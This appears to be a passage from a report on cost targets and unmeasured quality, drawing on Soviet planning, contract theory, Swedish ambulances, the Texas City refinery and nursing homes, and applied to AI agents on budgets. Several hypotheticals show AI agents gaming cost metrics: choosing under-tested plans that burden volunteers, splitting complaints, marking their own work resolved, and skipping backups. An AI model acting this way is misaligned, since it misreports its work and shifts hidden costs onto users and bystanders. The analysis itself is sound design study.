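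An AI agent with no stake in later tasks has no reason to hold back. An agent that keeps a memory and a long-running budget might have one, and so might the company that sells it. But even when nobody holds back, a ratchet can do damage by locking in costs that the agent has already shifted to others. In the open-source example, the agent chose the half-tested plan B, at a measured cost of 70, over the thorough plan A, at 100. If the principal then sets the next budget at 70, plan A is over budget, and even an agent that wanted to spare the volunteers couldn't choose it.

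### Free land, air and water

Soviet accounts left out some costs even when managers made no effort to hide them. Harrison lists the failure to price land and capital among the faults of Soviet prices. Marshall Goldman's 1972 book *The Spoils of Progress* attributes much of the country's pollution to a similar gap. Clean air and water cost a factory little or nothing, so it had no financial reason to use them sparingly. Goldman also describes how builders on the Black Sea coast took pebbles and sand from the beaches as free building material, which left the shore exposed to erosion.

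State ownership of both the factory and the river didn't remove the externality, because each manager answered for a separate set of accounts. Suppose a factory could clean its waste water for 40,000 rubles a year and prevent a loss of 100,000 rubles at a state fishery downstream. The state would gain 60,000 rubles overall, but the factory's manager would report costs 40,000 rubles higher, and the fishery's manager would get the credit for the larger catch.

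The same can happen between departments of any organization. In the benefits office example, the longer form saved the clerks time but sent more appeals to the hearings department.

### New indicators after 1965

By the 1960s Soviet economists knew a good deal about these problems. *Liberman Proposal*, the economist Evsei Liberman's reform scheme, would have given enterprises plans only for product volume, assortment and delivery dates, and let them plan their own costs. It acknowledged the difficulty that enterprises' own calculations were usually "far lower than their true potentials".

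The 1965 reform did not go that far. It cut the number of compulsory indicators and added one for profitability, according to *Liberman Reforms*. Von Geldern explains in *The Responsive Economy* that targets now counted goods sold instead of goods produced, and that enterprises paid a small charge on their capital and could reinvest their profits. Each change closed a known gap. Unsold goods no longer counted toward the plan, and idle machines were no longer free.

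But the new rules created new gaps. Fedorenko pointed out in 1967 that the bonus fund was a percentage of the planned wage bill, so an enterprise that employed fewer people could get a smaller fund. Managers therefore tended to overstate the wages they needed and keep more workers than necessary. The fund for new investment was a percentage of the value of the enterprise's capital, which discouraged managers from selling surplus equipment. At 43 enterprises that joined the reform early, sales of such equipment came to only 0.1 percent of the value of their capital, although Fedorenko attributed this mainly to a shortage of truly redundant equipment.

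Profits at the reformed enterprises rose by almost 25 percent in 1966, and employment was 0.8 percent below plan. The economist Birman (1967) declared in *Profit Today*, an article in the party journal *Kommunist*, that fears about weaker discipline had proved unfounded. Fedorenko was more careful. The ministries had moved their most efficient enterprises to the new system first, so comparing them with the rest proved little. The reports also didn't break down where the extra profit had come from. Data from individual factories could fill part of that gap. At the Kosino knitted-goods factory, lower production costs accounted for 69 percent of the increase in profit, but that figure doesn't show whether the factory wasted less yarn or made thinner sweaters.

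The reform eventually failed, and gaming was only one of several causes. Von Geldern stresses that managers still couldn't set prices, but gives most weight to human factors, such as workers' resistance to tighter discipline. The reform's first two years are still a warning to anyone replacing a bad cost target with a better one, because a bonus or budget set as a percentage of some amount gives people a reason to inflate that amount, whatever the original target was.

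### A checklist

The following questions can be asked about any cost target before an agent starts work. The predictions are for an AI agent that answers a retailer's customer messages and must lower its computing cost per resolved message.

1. **What does the work use that the cost figure leaves out?** The agent will use more of it, for example by asking customers to look up order numbers that the retailer already has.
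2. **What does the quality check miss?** If the check covers politeness and speed, answers will become polite, quick and less accurate.
3. **Can the agent choose its tasks?** Easy questions will stay with the agent, and difficult ones will go to human staff, whose time is in another budget.
4. **Can the agent change what counts as a unit?** One complaint may turn into three messages, each cheap and each "resolved".
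5. **Which costs arrive after the measurement?** The agent will stop updating the notes that the next conversation depends on.
6. **Who can't go elsewhere?** A customer with a warranty claim has to deal with this retailer, so poor service to that customer loses few sales.
7. **Who writes the record?** If the agent itself marks messages as resolved, some of them won't be.
8. **How does this result affect the next target?** A budget based on last month's spending will make last month's shortcuts permanent.
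9. **Who else benefits from a good figure?** That person shouldn't be the only one who checks it.

Few principals can guard against all nine, so it makes sense to start with those that save the agent the most and are least likely to draw a complaint. The number of known cases is a poor guide to which ones these are. Only five of the party cases Harrison classified involved hidden inputs, and all five came to light because an insider reported the manager for something else.

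## Deciding how hard to press on cost when quality is noncontractible

The retailer in that checklist could close one gap by forbidding its agent from passing difficult questions to human staff, and then another by forbidding it from splitting one complaint into three messages. But it would struggle to write a rule requiring answers that fit the customer's problem. *Noncontractible quality* is quality that matters but that nobody can specify and verify well enough to enforce. The more of it a task involves, the more carefully a principal has to decide how strongly, if at all, to reward savings.

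### Why contracts leave things out

A complete contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The parties may not have thought of these cases, or may have found them too expensive to write down. Parties also leave out terms that no court could check. For example, a prison's owner may see that the guards have become careless but be unable to prove it to a judge.

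When a contract doesn't specify some aspect of quality, the supplier needs another reason to provide it, such as the hope of further orders. Konkurrensverket (2025), the Swedish Competition Authority, finds that this reason is often too weak once a supplier has won a public tender. Long-term relationships and mutual trust matter more in private contracts.

### When a fixed wage beats a bonus

Strong rewards can make the problem worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills tested.

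Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and reasoning, which nothing measures. One more unit of effort is worth B₁ to the school if it goes into basic skills and B₂ if it goes into reasoning. The teacher does some of both without a bonus, but work on one makes work on the other more tiring. For each extra unit of effort that a bonus draws into basic skills, the teacher withdraws k units from reasoning. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per unit is

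α = B₁ − kB₂

With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and k = 0.5, the bonus should be 6 instead of 10. If k rises to 1, it should be only 2. If reasoning is also worth 12 instead of 8, the formula gives −2, but a teacher can easily do worse on purpose, so the best practical bonus is zero. An inaccurate test reduces the best bonus further if the teacher dislikes risk. But if work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the school should pay more than 10.

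Holmstrom and Milgrom's second, more extreme example is home remodeling. Remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial builders' contracts often include one. In the model, the builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't care how they are divided between speed and unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix and get it. If the contract pays anything for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

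The result assumes that the builder cares only about the fee and the total hours. A builder who took pride in the work could probably resist a small bonus. But the example shows that a weak incentive isn't necessarily safe, because even a tiny reward determines behavior when there is no competing motive.

Strong rewards for current sales do less damage when the person rewarded owns the business, because an owner who lets it run down loses part of its value. Hired managers and AI agents don't bear that loss. In the data that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus on sales or profits.

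An employer can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and use strong incentives only in the first. A principal could give a cost target to the agent that writes code but not to the agent that reviews it. This helps only if the coding agent can't save money by handing the reviewer worse code, the way plan B saved money by leaving the volunteers worse off.

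### Contractors and public employees

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. In their model, the manager of a prison can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when the manager hires cheaper guards. Quality work adds β(i), net of its expenses. The contract is too vague to require or forbid either. Counting the manager's effort as a cost, the total gain is

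c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i

This is largest when one more unit of each kind of effort returns exactly its cost of one unit, so that c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime marks the effect of a little more effort.

A contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without permission. The contractor keeps the saving and ignores the lost quality, and so cuts costs until c′(e) = 1. A public employee needs the government's permission for the same change. The two bargain over the net benefit, c(e) − b(e), which the model assumes they split equally, so the employee stops when ½[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1.

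Suppose that effort e saves 20√e and lowers quality by e. Then c′(e) = 10/√e and b′(e) = 1.

| Choice | Condition | Effort | Saving | Lost quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 10/√e − 1 = 1 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Contractor | 10/√e = 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Public employee | ½(10/√e − 1) = 1 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The contractor saves three times as much as the employee and would look far better in the accounts, but the lost quality and the effort offset the entire saving. The employee cuts costs too little but still achieves most of the possible gain.

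Whether the contractor or the employee produces the larger net gain depends on how much cost-cutting lowers quality. If each unit of effort lowered quality by only 0.2, the contractor's net gain would be 80 and the employee's about 66. The two are equal when each unit lowers quality by about 0.41, so that the contractor gives up about 41 of quality to save 200. Hart and colleagues assume that further cost-cutting never lowers quality by more than it saves, which holds in the main example up to an effort of 100, where the contractor stops. Without that assumption, a contractor could do net harm. If each unit of effort lowered quality by 1.5, the net gain would be −50.

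A contractor also has at least as much reason as an employee to improve quality. The contractor negotiates with the government over payment for an improvement and receives half its value. An employee receives at most half, and less if the government can hire a replacement and keep part of the benefit. If the government could keep half the benefit that way and split the rest with the employee, the employee would receive a quarter. The employee's cost-cutting in the main example would then bring a net gain of 32, while the contractor's brings none. If quality work adds 20√i, it brings a net gain of 75 under the contractor and about 44 under the employee. The totals are therefore 75 for the contractor and about 76 for the employee, so the choice between them makes little difference.

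In the model, contractors are always cheaper than in-house provision, but their quality may be higher or lower. In-house provision is better when cost-cutting seriously damages quality and the employee is not much worse than a contractor at improving it. Competition strengthens the case for contracting if customers can judge quality and switch providers, because the contractor then loses income whenever quality drops.

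Having to ask permission restrains the employee, and a principal can copy this by requiring an AI agent to ask before it drops a check or changes its method. But Hart and colleagues assume that the government wants what the public wants. A company has no such stake in the volunteers' time, so it may approve plan B if its agent proposes it. Requiring permission protects the quality that the principal cares about, but it protects people whose costs are unpriced only if the person giving permission cares about them too.

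### Ambulances in Stockholm

A study of ambulances in Stockholm County tested the model's predictions in unusually good conditions. The county pays for all its ambulances, but private firms run some and a public company runs the rest. The county chose the private firms by lowest bid and paid them an almost entirely fixed annual amount. It could fine them for slow departures or missing staff but not for poor health outcomes.

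Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, analyzed nearly 1.1 million ambulance assignments from 2009 to 2016. Patients could not choose their ambulance, and dispatchers generally sent the nearest one available, whoever ran it. Private ambulances mostly served the suburbs, where patients were younger and healthier, so a simple comparison would mislead. Knutsson and Tyrefors instead compared patients who called from the same small area, roughly 190 by 140 meters. Within each area, whether a patient got a public or private ambulance depended largely on which was free and close by. Of 36 patient characteristics predating the call, only two differed significantly between the groups, about as many as chance would produce.

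Private ambulances did better on what the county monitored. They set off 8 seconds sooner and reached patients 61 seconds sooner. They also cost €93.90 per hour of service, against €116.70 for the public company, which is about 20 percent less. (The paper gives 24 percent, which is how much more the public company cost.)

Mortality among private ambulance patients was 0.1 percentage points higher within a day and 0.42 points higher within three years. About 31 percent of all patients died within three years, so the second figure is a relative increase of 1.4 percent. Private ambulances served about 100,000 patients a year, which implies about 420 additional deaths for each year of service. By the most cautious estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth €10 million a year, while private provision saved at most €6.2 million.

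The most likely explanation is what the crews did after they arrived. Private crews were 35 percent more likely to record a vague diagnosis such as "general other", and they identified fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease. They left 32 percent more patients at home. Diagnosis of cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, did not differ. The crews had no financial reason to leave people at home, since their firms were not paid per trip.

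Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the difference to staffing. About 13 percent of the public company's employees left each year, compared with 21 percent at the private firms, whose staff also worked longer hours for lower hourly pay. This part of the evidence is weaker because some of it comes from newspapers and unions, and the estimates of staff's cognitive skills are imprecise. The county also had only one public company and two or three private firms at a time, so it is hard to separate the effect of private ownership from that of how these particular firms were run.

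Still, the pattern fits Hart and colleagues' model closely. A county official who looked only at cost and response times would have concluded that the private firms were better at everything.

### Elderly care and the opposite result

Another Swedish study, *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014), found that private provision can reduce both costs and deaths. It examined 276 of the country's 290 municipalities, 85 of which opened elderly care to outside providers between 1990 and 2009, and compared changes in mortality in those 85 with changes elsewhere. To allow for local shocks, such as a budget crisis that harmed everyone's health, it also compared people aged 70 and over with people in their sixties, few of whom live in nursing homes.

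Opening elderly care to outside providers reduced mortality among the older group by 1.7 percent, although the researchers had expected quality to suffer. If the whole effect came from nursing homes, it would add about four weeks to a new resident's life expectancy of two years. The cost per resident also fell by 1.7 percent, but total spending did not change.

The ambulance study has the stronger design because patients were assigned largely by chance. The elderly-care study depends on the assumption that, without the reform, the mortality gap between the two age groups would have changed in the same way in both sets of municipalities. The gap followed similar paths in both sets before the reforms, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

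But both results could be correct, partly because the studies measured different things. Knutsson and Tyrefors compare private with public ambulances in a system that already had both. Bergman and colleagues measure the effect of opening a whole municipality to competition, which may also have improved the homes that remained public. Only about 10 percent of Swedish nursing homes were private in 2008, so public homes plausibly account for some of the improvement.

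Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the ambulance result may differ because patients could not choose their provider. The elderly-care study weakens this explanation, because only a handful of municipalities let residents choose during the study period. In most places, the municipality selected the provider through a tender.

The municipality's own choices may matter more. Before a stricter procurement law in 2008, Swedish buyers had considerable freedom in selecting a winner. A care company that neglected its residents could therefore lose future contracts even if nobody could prove a breach, and those contracts were valuable because the market was growing quickly. The ambulance firms, by contrast, had five-year contracts in a market that no new firm could enter before the next auction, and many of their patients met a crew only once, in an emergency.

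Bad care is probably also easier to notice in a nursing home than in an ambulance. Relatives visit for months and can see whether a resident is clean and fed, while few people could tell that an ambulance crew had overlooked a heart condition. Bergman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Shin-Yi Chou that fits this explanation. It found that for-profit nursing homes gave worse care than non-profit ones only when residents had dementia or no close living relatives.

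The effect of competition also depends on what providers compete on. A study of British hospitals, also cited by Bergman and colleagues, found that competition between 1991 and 1997, when hospitals negotiated their prices, shortened waiting times but worsened quality that nobody measured or published. Later British studies found that competition improved care when the government fixed prices. Hospitals then had to attract patients by being better instead of cheaper. Fixed prices can't be the full explanation, however, because Swedish care companies did compete on price.

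### Whether tighter contracts help

An obvious response to the ambulance deaths is to write a better contract. Stockholm took a step toward this in 2011 by giving quality a 25 percent weight in judging bids. But it kept the same structure of fines, which could not exceed 3 percent of a contract's value. The study's main estimate pools the years before and after this change, so it doesn't show whether the change helped.

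Paying providers directly for patient survival would be difficult because the county would need a lot of data and a reliable way to adjust for how ill the patients were, and providers might avoid the sickest people. A contract can instead specify things that usually go with quality, and Stockholm did require a specialist nurse in every emergency ambulance. But firms could meet that requirement with a tired or inexperienced nurse. Knutsson and Tyrefors also warn that a very detailed contract removes much of a private firm's freedom to cut costs, which was the reason for hiring it. They suggest non-profit providers as a possible compromise, though none competed for these contracts.

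The two researchers have since begun to evaluate a later change in Stockholm's requirements. They are studying whether more expertise in tendering can overcome the low quality that theory predicts, but *Procure Better*, the project description from their research institute, IFN, gives no results. The evidence doesn't yet show that tighter contracts solved the problem. It can also be hard to tell how well suppliers meet the quality terms already in their contracts. The Swedish government asked Konkurrensverket to propose a method for assessing this, and the agency responded with a report in 2025.

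### Lowest bids and fixed prices

Choosing the lowest bid can also favor firms that plan to spend less on quality. Suppose two ambulance firms offer the same number of vehicles and the same response times. One plans to spend €4 an hour on training and bids €98, and the other plans no training and bids €94. If the contract doesn't mention training, the second firm wins before either has responded to any incentive. A principal who picks the cheapest AI agent among those that pass a benchmark runs the same risk, since a developer can save money on whatever the benchmark doesn't measure.

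The price in the winning bid may not be the final price either. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004) studied highway repair contracts, which buyers often change after choosing the lowest bidder. They estimated that renegotiation costs are an important influence on bids, so buyers pay for an incomplete contract partly through higher bids.

The type of contract also determines how hard the buyer presses on cost. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Under a *cost-plus* contract, the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the supplier gains little or nothing by saving. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, show that a fixed price gives a stronger incentive to save but requires another negotiation each time the plan changes. Cost-plus contracts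 therefore suit more complex projects better, because those projects need more changes.

Suppose a builder on a fixed-price contract would find $80,000 of savings on an office renovation that a builder on a cost-plus contract wouldn't look for. Each change of plan costs $10,000 in delays and argument under the fixed price and nothing under cost-plus. The fixed price is then better if the client makes fewer than eight changes, and cost-plus is better if there are more than eight. This calculation assumes that none of the savings reduce quality. If $50,000 of them come from thinner insulation that the client would have paid $60,000 to avoid, the benefit of the fixed price falls to $20,000, and cost-plus is better from the third change onward.

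Giving an AI agent a budget and crediting it for the money it leaves unspent is like a fixed-price contract, while letting it spend what the task needs, as long as someone reviews and can challenge the spending, is like cost-plus. A fixed price suits a task such as converting files to a new format, where the instructions rarely change and the principal can check the output. An open-ended task such as investigating a customer's complaint is closer to the complex projects for which Bajari and Tadelis recommend cost-plus.

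### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this comparison holds quite generally. A *reward function* is the rule that scores an AI system's behavior, usually during training, and it resembles a contract that sets what each action will earn. Designers leave things out of it for much the same reasons people leave things out of contracts. They can't foresee every situation, adding detail takes work, and they don't know how to score some goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them instead of treating them as mistakes.

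Unlike a human worker, who has personal interests, an AI system in principle has only the goals its designer gives it. But it still has an incentive to act against the designer's wishes if the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

Another difference is that norms and penalties outside the contract also guide human workers. The box-moving robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" knocks over a vase in its path, but a human mover with an equally short contract would walk around it. The mover knows that breaking the vase might mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed, even if the contract doesn't say so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult the norms around them. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

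Today's language models are in a better position than that robot. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the incomplete-contract argument to these models and note that they absorb many signals about norms and values from their training data. An agent built on such a model may check its work or avoid wasting a stranger's time without being rewarded for it, much as a teacher teaches some reasoning without a bonus. Multitask theory suggests that a strong reward for low cost would weaken these habits. The danger is probably greater when developers train an agent on that reward than when a user only asks it to keep costs down, although a capable agent may take such a request very seriously.

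A principal can't always reduce the pressure to cut costs by making the reward smaller. In the earlier example of the contractor, the government could in theory let the contractor keep only half of each saving. The contractor would then stop at an effort of 25, which is the best level, because further savings would no longer be worth the effort. Hart and colleagues rule out such sharing because they assume that nobody can verify the contractor's costs. An AI agent's computing bill is easy to verify, but sharing doesn't work on an agent that has no other reason to stop, because the plan that minimizes the whole bill also minimizes half of it.

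The size of the reward for cutting cost matters once the objective includes something else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car whose designer can easily reward speed but can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. They suggest that the reward for speed may have to be weaker than seems ideal so that it doesn't overwhelm the reward for consideration. Similarly, a principal could judge an agent on its computing bill plus a rough estimate of the time it takes from other people. Putting less weight on the bill would then change what the agent does.

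Without such an estimate, the principal can stop rewarding savings once the cost falls below a certain level. In the open-source example, the agent picked plan B because it was cheaper than the thorough plan A and still met the success floor. If the principal instead sets a budget of 100, the measured cost of plan A, and asks for the plan most likely to succeed within it, the agent picks A. The principal pays 30 more, and the volunteers avoid a cost of 55. With a budget of 90, plan A is too expensive and the agent goes back to B, so the principal has to know what careful work costs before setting the budget.

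## Finding harm that comes late or rarely

A budget can be too small for careful work without anyone noticing for years. This is because the saving appears in the accounts as soon as the agent skips a check, while the harm may come after the accounts close or be so rare that it doesn't happen while anyone is watching.

Suppose a company saves 10 a year by no longer inspecting a storage tank, which adds a 1 percent chance each year of a leak that costs 2,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 a year, so on average the company loses 10 a year more than it saves. But the chance of ten years without a leak is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. If there is no leak in that time, the accounts show a saving of 100 and no loss, and the manager who stopped the inspections looks prudent. If the company couldn't pay the full 2,000, its own expected loss would be smaller, so it would have even less reason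 to inspect the tank.

A clean record is weak evidence that a risk like this is low. If the yearly chance of a leak were 5 percent, the expected loss would be ten times the saving, but about 60 percent of decades would pass without a leak. At 1 percent, someone would have to watch the tank for almost 300 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a leak.

Even a harm that is sure to happen can go unnoticed if it comes late, as when Soviet managers put off maintenance. If neglecting a pipe saves 10 a year but leads to a bill of 100 in the fifth year, a reviewer who checks after three years will see only a saving of 30.

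An AI agent that handles 100,000 tasks a month would make a one-in-10,000 mistake about ten times a month. Some rare harms should therefore be easier to find when an agent causes them than when a factory does, but only if the people affected can report them to someone who knows that an agent was involved.

### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

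Operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapor. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

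The Texas City refinery had been cutting costs for over a decade. Under Amoco, its previous owner, and then BP, fixed costs such as pay, training and routine maintenance fell by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999. After the two companies merged, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs to at least 25 percent below the 1998 level by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting maintenance, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills.

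The drum was a 1950s design with no flare, a device that burns off escaping vapor. A flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, according to a summary that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) released with its report. Over 15 years, engineers and planners proposed several times to remove such drums from the refinery, but every proposal failed, mainly because of cost. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it big enough to serve the drum's unit too. A smaller line would save $150,000, and a manager answered that they should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

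That saving was one ten-thousandth of the later loss. Even ignoring the deaths, it was worthwhile only if the smaller line added less than 0.01 percentage points to the chance of such an accident over the life of the equipment. Connecting the second unit would also have cost something, so the real comparison is a little less lopsided. But the Board found that BP's executives cut spending without assessing the effect on safety.

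BP's own staff and auditors warned repeatedly about the refinery. In 2002, a new director found it "in complete decline", and an internal study raised the possibility of a major accident after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years. A follow-up study attributed these problems to a decade of falling maintenance spending. In 2003, auditors complained of a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money on hand instead of budgeting for the risks they knew about. Three major accidents in 2004 killed three people. Late that year, executives still asked for another 25 percent cut, and the refinery's head got less than half of it reversed. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

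By then, some of the earlier savings had led to higher costs. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003–2004, and much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison then showed that Texas City was spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so its managers set a goal to cut maintenance by 25 percent. They could not tell from the spending figure alone whether the refinery was wasteful or was paying for past neglect.

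Meanwhile, the injury rate, which was the safety figure executives watched, kept improving, and in July 2004 the site reported its best rate ever. That rate mostly reflects incidents such as falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. In the site's bonus plan, cost counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and the injury rate was the only safety measure. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 but did not affect bonuses. A BP spokesman later said that a 70 percent drop in injuries had led the company to believe conditions were improving, according to Grist's *Federal agency says cost-cutting a factor in fatal BP refinery explosion*.

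Shortly before the explosion, consultants surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees. They reported that managers found it more acceptable to save on equipment than on personal safety, because the consequences of saving on equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch". The refinery had had nine managers since 1997, so this expectation was realistic. Merritt, the Board's chairman, told Congress in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007) that managers would collect the reward for meeting cost targets and leave before the consequences arrived.

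### How much the cost cuts explain

The Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and pressure to produce had weakened safety at Texas City. It documented several of these links well. Cost was one reason the flare wasn't built, and the refinery shrank its central training staff from 28 to eight and halved the number of control-board operators for the unit. This evidence doesn't show that the 25 percent cut alone caused the explosion. Some of the failures would have cost very little to avoid. Nobody cleared the trailers before the startup or wrote down an important instruction about where to send the liquid.

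BP accepted responsibility for the accident but declared its "strong disagreement" with many of the Board's findings (EHS Today, *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report*, 2007). Its chief executive, John Browne, denied that cost-cutting was to blame for the safety failings at BP's refineries, Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The company pointed out that spending at Texas City had risen, particularly from 2001 to 2004, and said it had found no evidence that anyone knowingly put others at risk (CBS News, *Report Chides BP Over Fatal Fire*, 2006).

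The Board didn't deny the increase, but found that most of it went on environmental requirements and on responding to accidents and outages. An independent panel that reviewed BP's five US refineries could not establish whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs, according to the testimony of one of its members (Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*). Intent matters less to someone setting a cost target than it would in court, because an agent can shift costs without ill will.

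Texas City can't show how often cost cuts do harm, because investigators studied it in such depth only after it exploded. The panel found significant safety problems at all five refineries, but only one had a disaster on this scale. Many plants that never exploded probably also have records of postponed repairs and memos from worried staff. To estimate the frequency, researchers need a large sample of organizations chosen for some reason other than a disaster.

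### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually plan to sell them within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, working paper, 2021, revised 2023) examines what happened when such firms bought US nursing homes. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms acquired. They also cover 4.2 million patients whose short stays were paid for by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

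The homes took in healthier patients after they changed hands, so a simple before-and-after comparison, which shows mortality rising by only about 2 percent, is misleading. Gupta and colleagues therefore used distance as an instrument, a variable that affects which home a patient enters but shouldn't otherwise affect survival. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so those who live closer to a private-equity home are more likely to enter one. Distance strongly predicted the choice and was not correlated with the health risks the researchers could observe.

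With this method, going to a private-equity home raised the probability of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11 percent. In a home where 15 of every 100 patients would have died anyway, this means fewer than two additional deaths per 100 patients, and no doctor could tell which deaths were the additional ones. The difference is detectable 15 days after discharge, and its size is stable for up to a year. A manager who looked only at what happened during the stay would miss much of it.

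Staffing explains part of the effect. Nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient-day after a purchase. The homes increased the number of registered nurses, who handle the more medical work, and seem to have maintained quality for high-risk patients. Relatively healthy patients accounted for the increase in deaths, perhaps because they depend more on someone having time to help them move about and keep clean. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), the first version of the study, attributes about a third of the effect to lower staffing and greater use of antipsychotic drugs.

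Gupta and colleagues describe the overall effects as "nuanced", and some patients did slightly better in private-equity homes. Their method doesn't fully account for how buyers chose their targets, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if buyers chose different homes. Earlier studies that they cite had mixed results. One, of five chains in Ohio, found little sign of worse quality, and another found that private equity increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones.

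The study is also about ownership, not a cost target. Reported net income didn't change after a purchase, while interest payments rose by more than 200 percent, so a home may have saved on staff to pay its lenders. Still, the study helps explain why opening elderly care to competition in Sweden could have the opposite result. Because US patients and their families respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings, and government pays about 75 percent of the average home's revenue, a home that relies more than most on Medicare loses little money when its care gets worse. Quality fell mainly in such homes.

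### Earnings targets and injuries at work

Public companies face a target every quarter, when investors compare their earnings with analysts' forecasts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether workers are injured more often when firms try to meet this target. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the accounts of 868 firms, for a sample of more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces. They singled out firms that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these firms are more likely to have strained to meet it.

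At firms that narrowly met earnings forecasts, about one employee in 24 had a recorded injury in a year, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The two researchers' own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the difference at roughly 12 percent. Injuries were more frequent where these firms had cut discretionary spending and where each worker produced more. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers inferred safety cuts from discretionary spending, a much broader category. Firms that narrowly meet forecasts may also differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

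The pattern was weaker where injuries had consequences for managers sooner: in states where injuries raise insurance costs, in heavily unionized industries, and among firms with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Later studies have found similar patterns in other unmeasured costs. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US firms close to their earnings forecasts released 15 percent more toxic material, and a 2021 study in which such firms were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. A 2023 study found injury rates 10 percent higher at firms under attack from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

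Financial scrutiny doesn't always do harm, though. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and managers there are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Worker safety also improved in the two years after private equity firms took public companies private. The apparent conflict with the nursing-home study may arise because the next buyer will inspect records of workplace injuries but probably won't see deaths that occur two months after discharge.

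### Warning signs to check before the harm

A disaster usually requires several failures to coincide, each more common than the disaster itself, and an overseer can measure those failures one at a time. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, and one backup in 100 fails to restore. If the two failures are independent, files are permanently lost once in a million tasks. Now suppose the agent saves money by no longer maintaining the backups, and one in ten fails to restore. The risk is ten times higher, but an agent that does 12,000 tasks a year still has an 89 percent chance of going the year without a permanent loss. Thirty trial restores would have a 96 percent chance of finding a bad backup.

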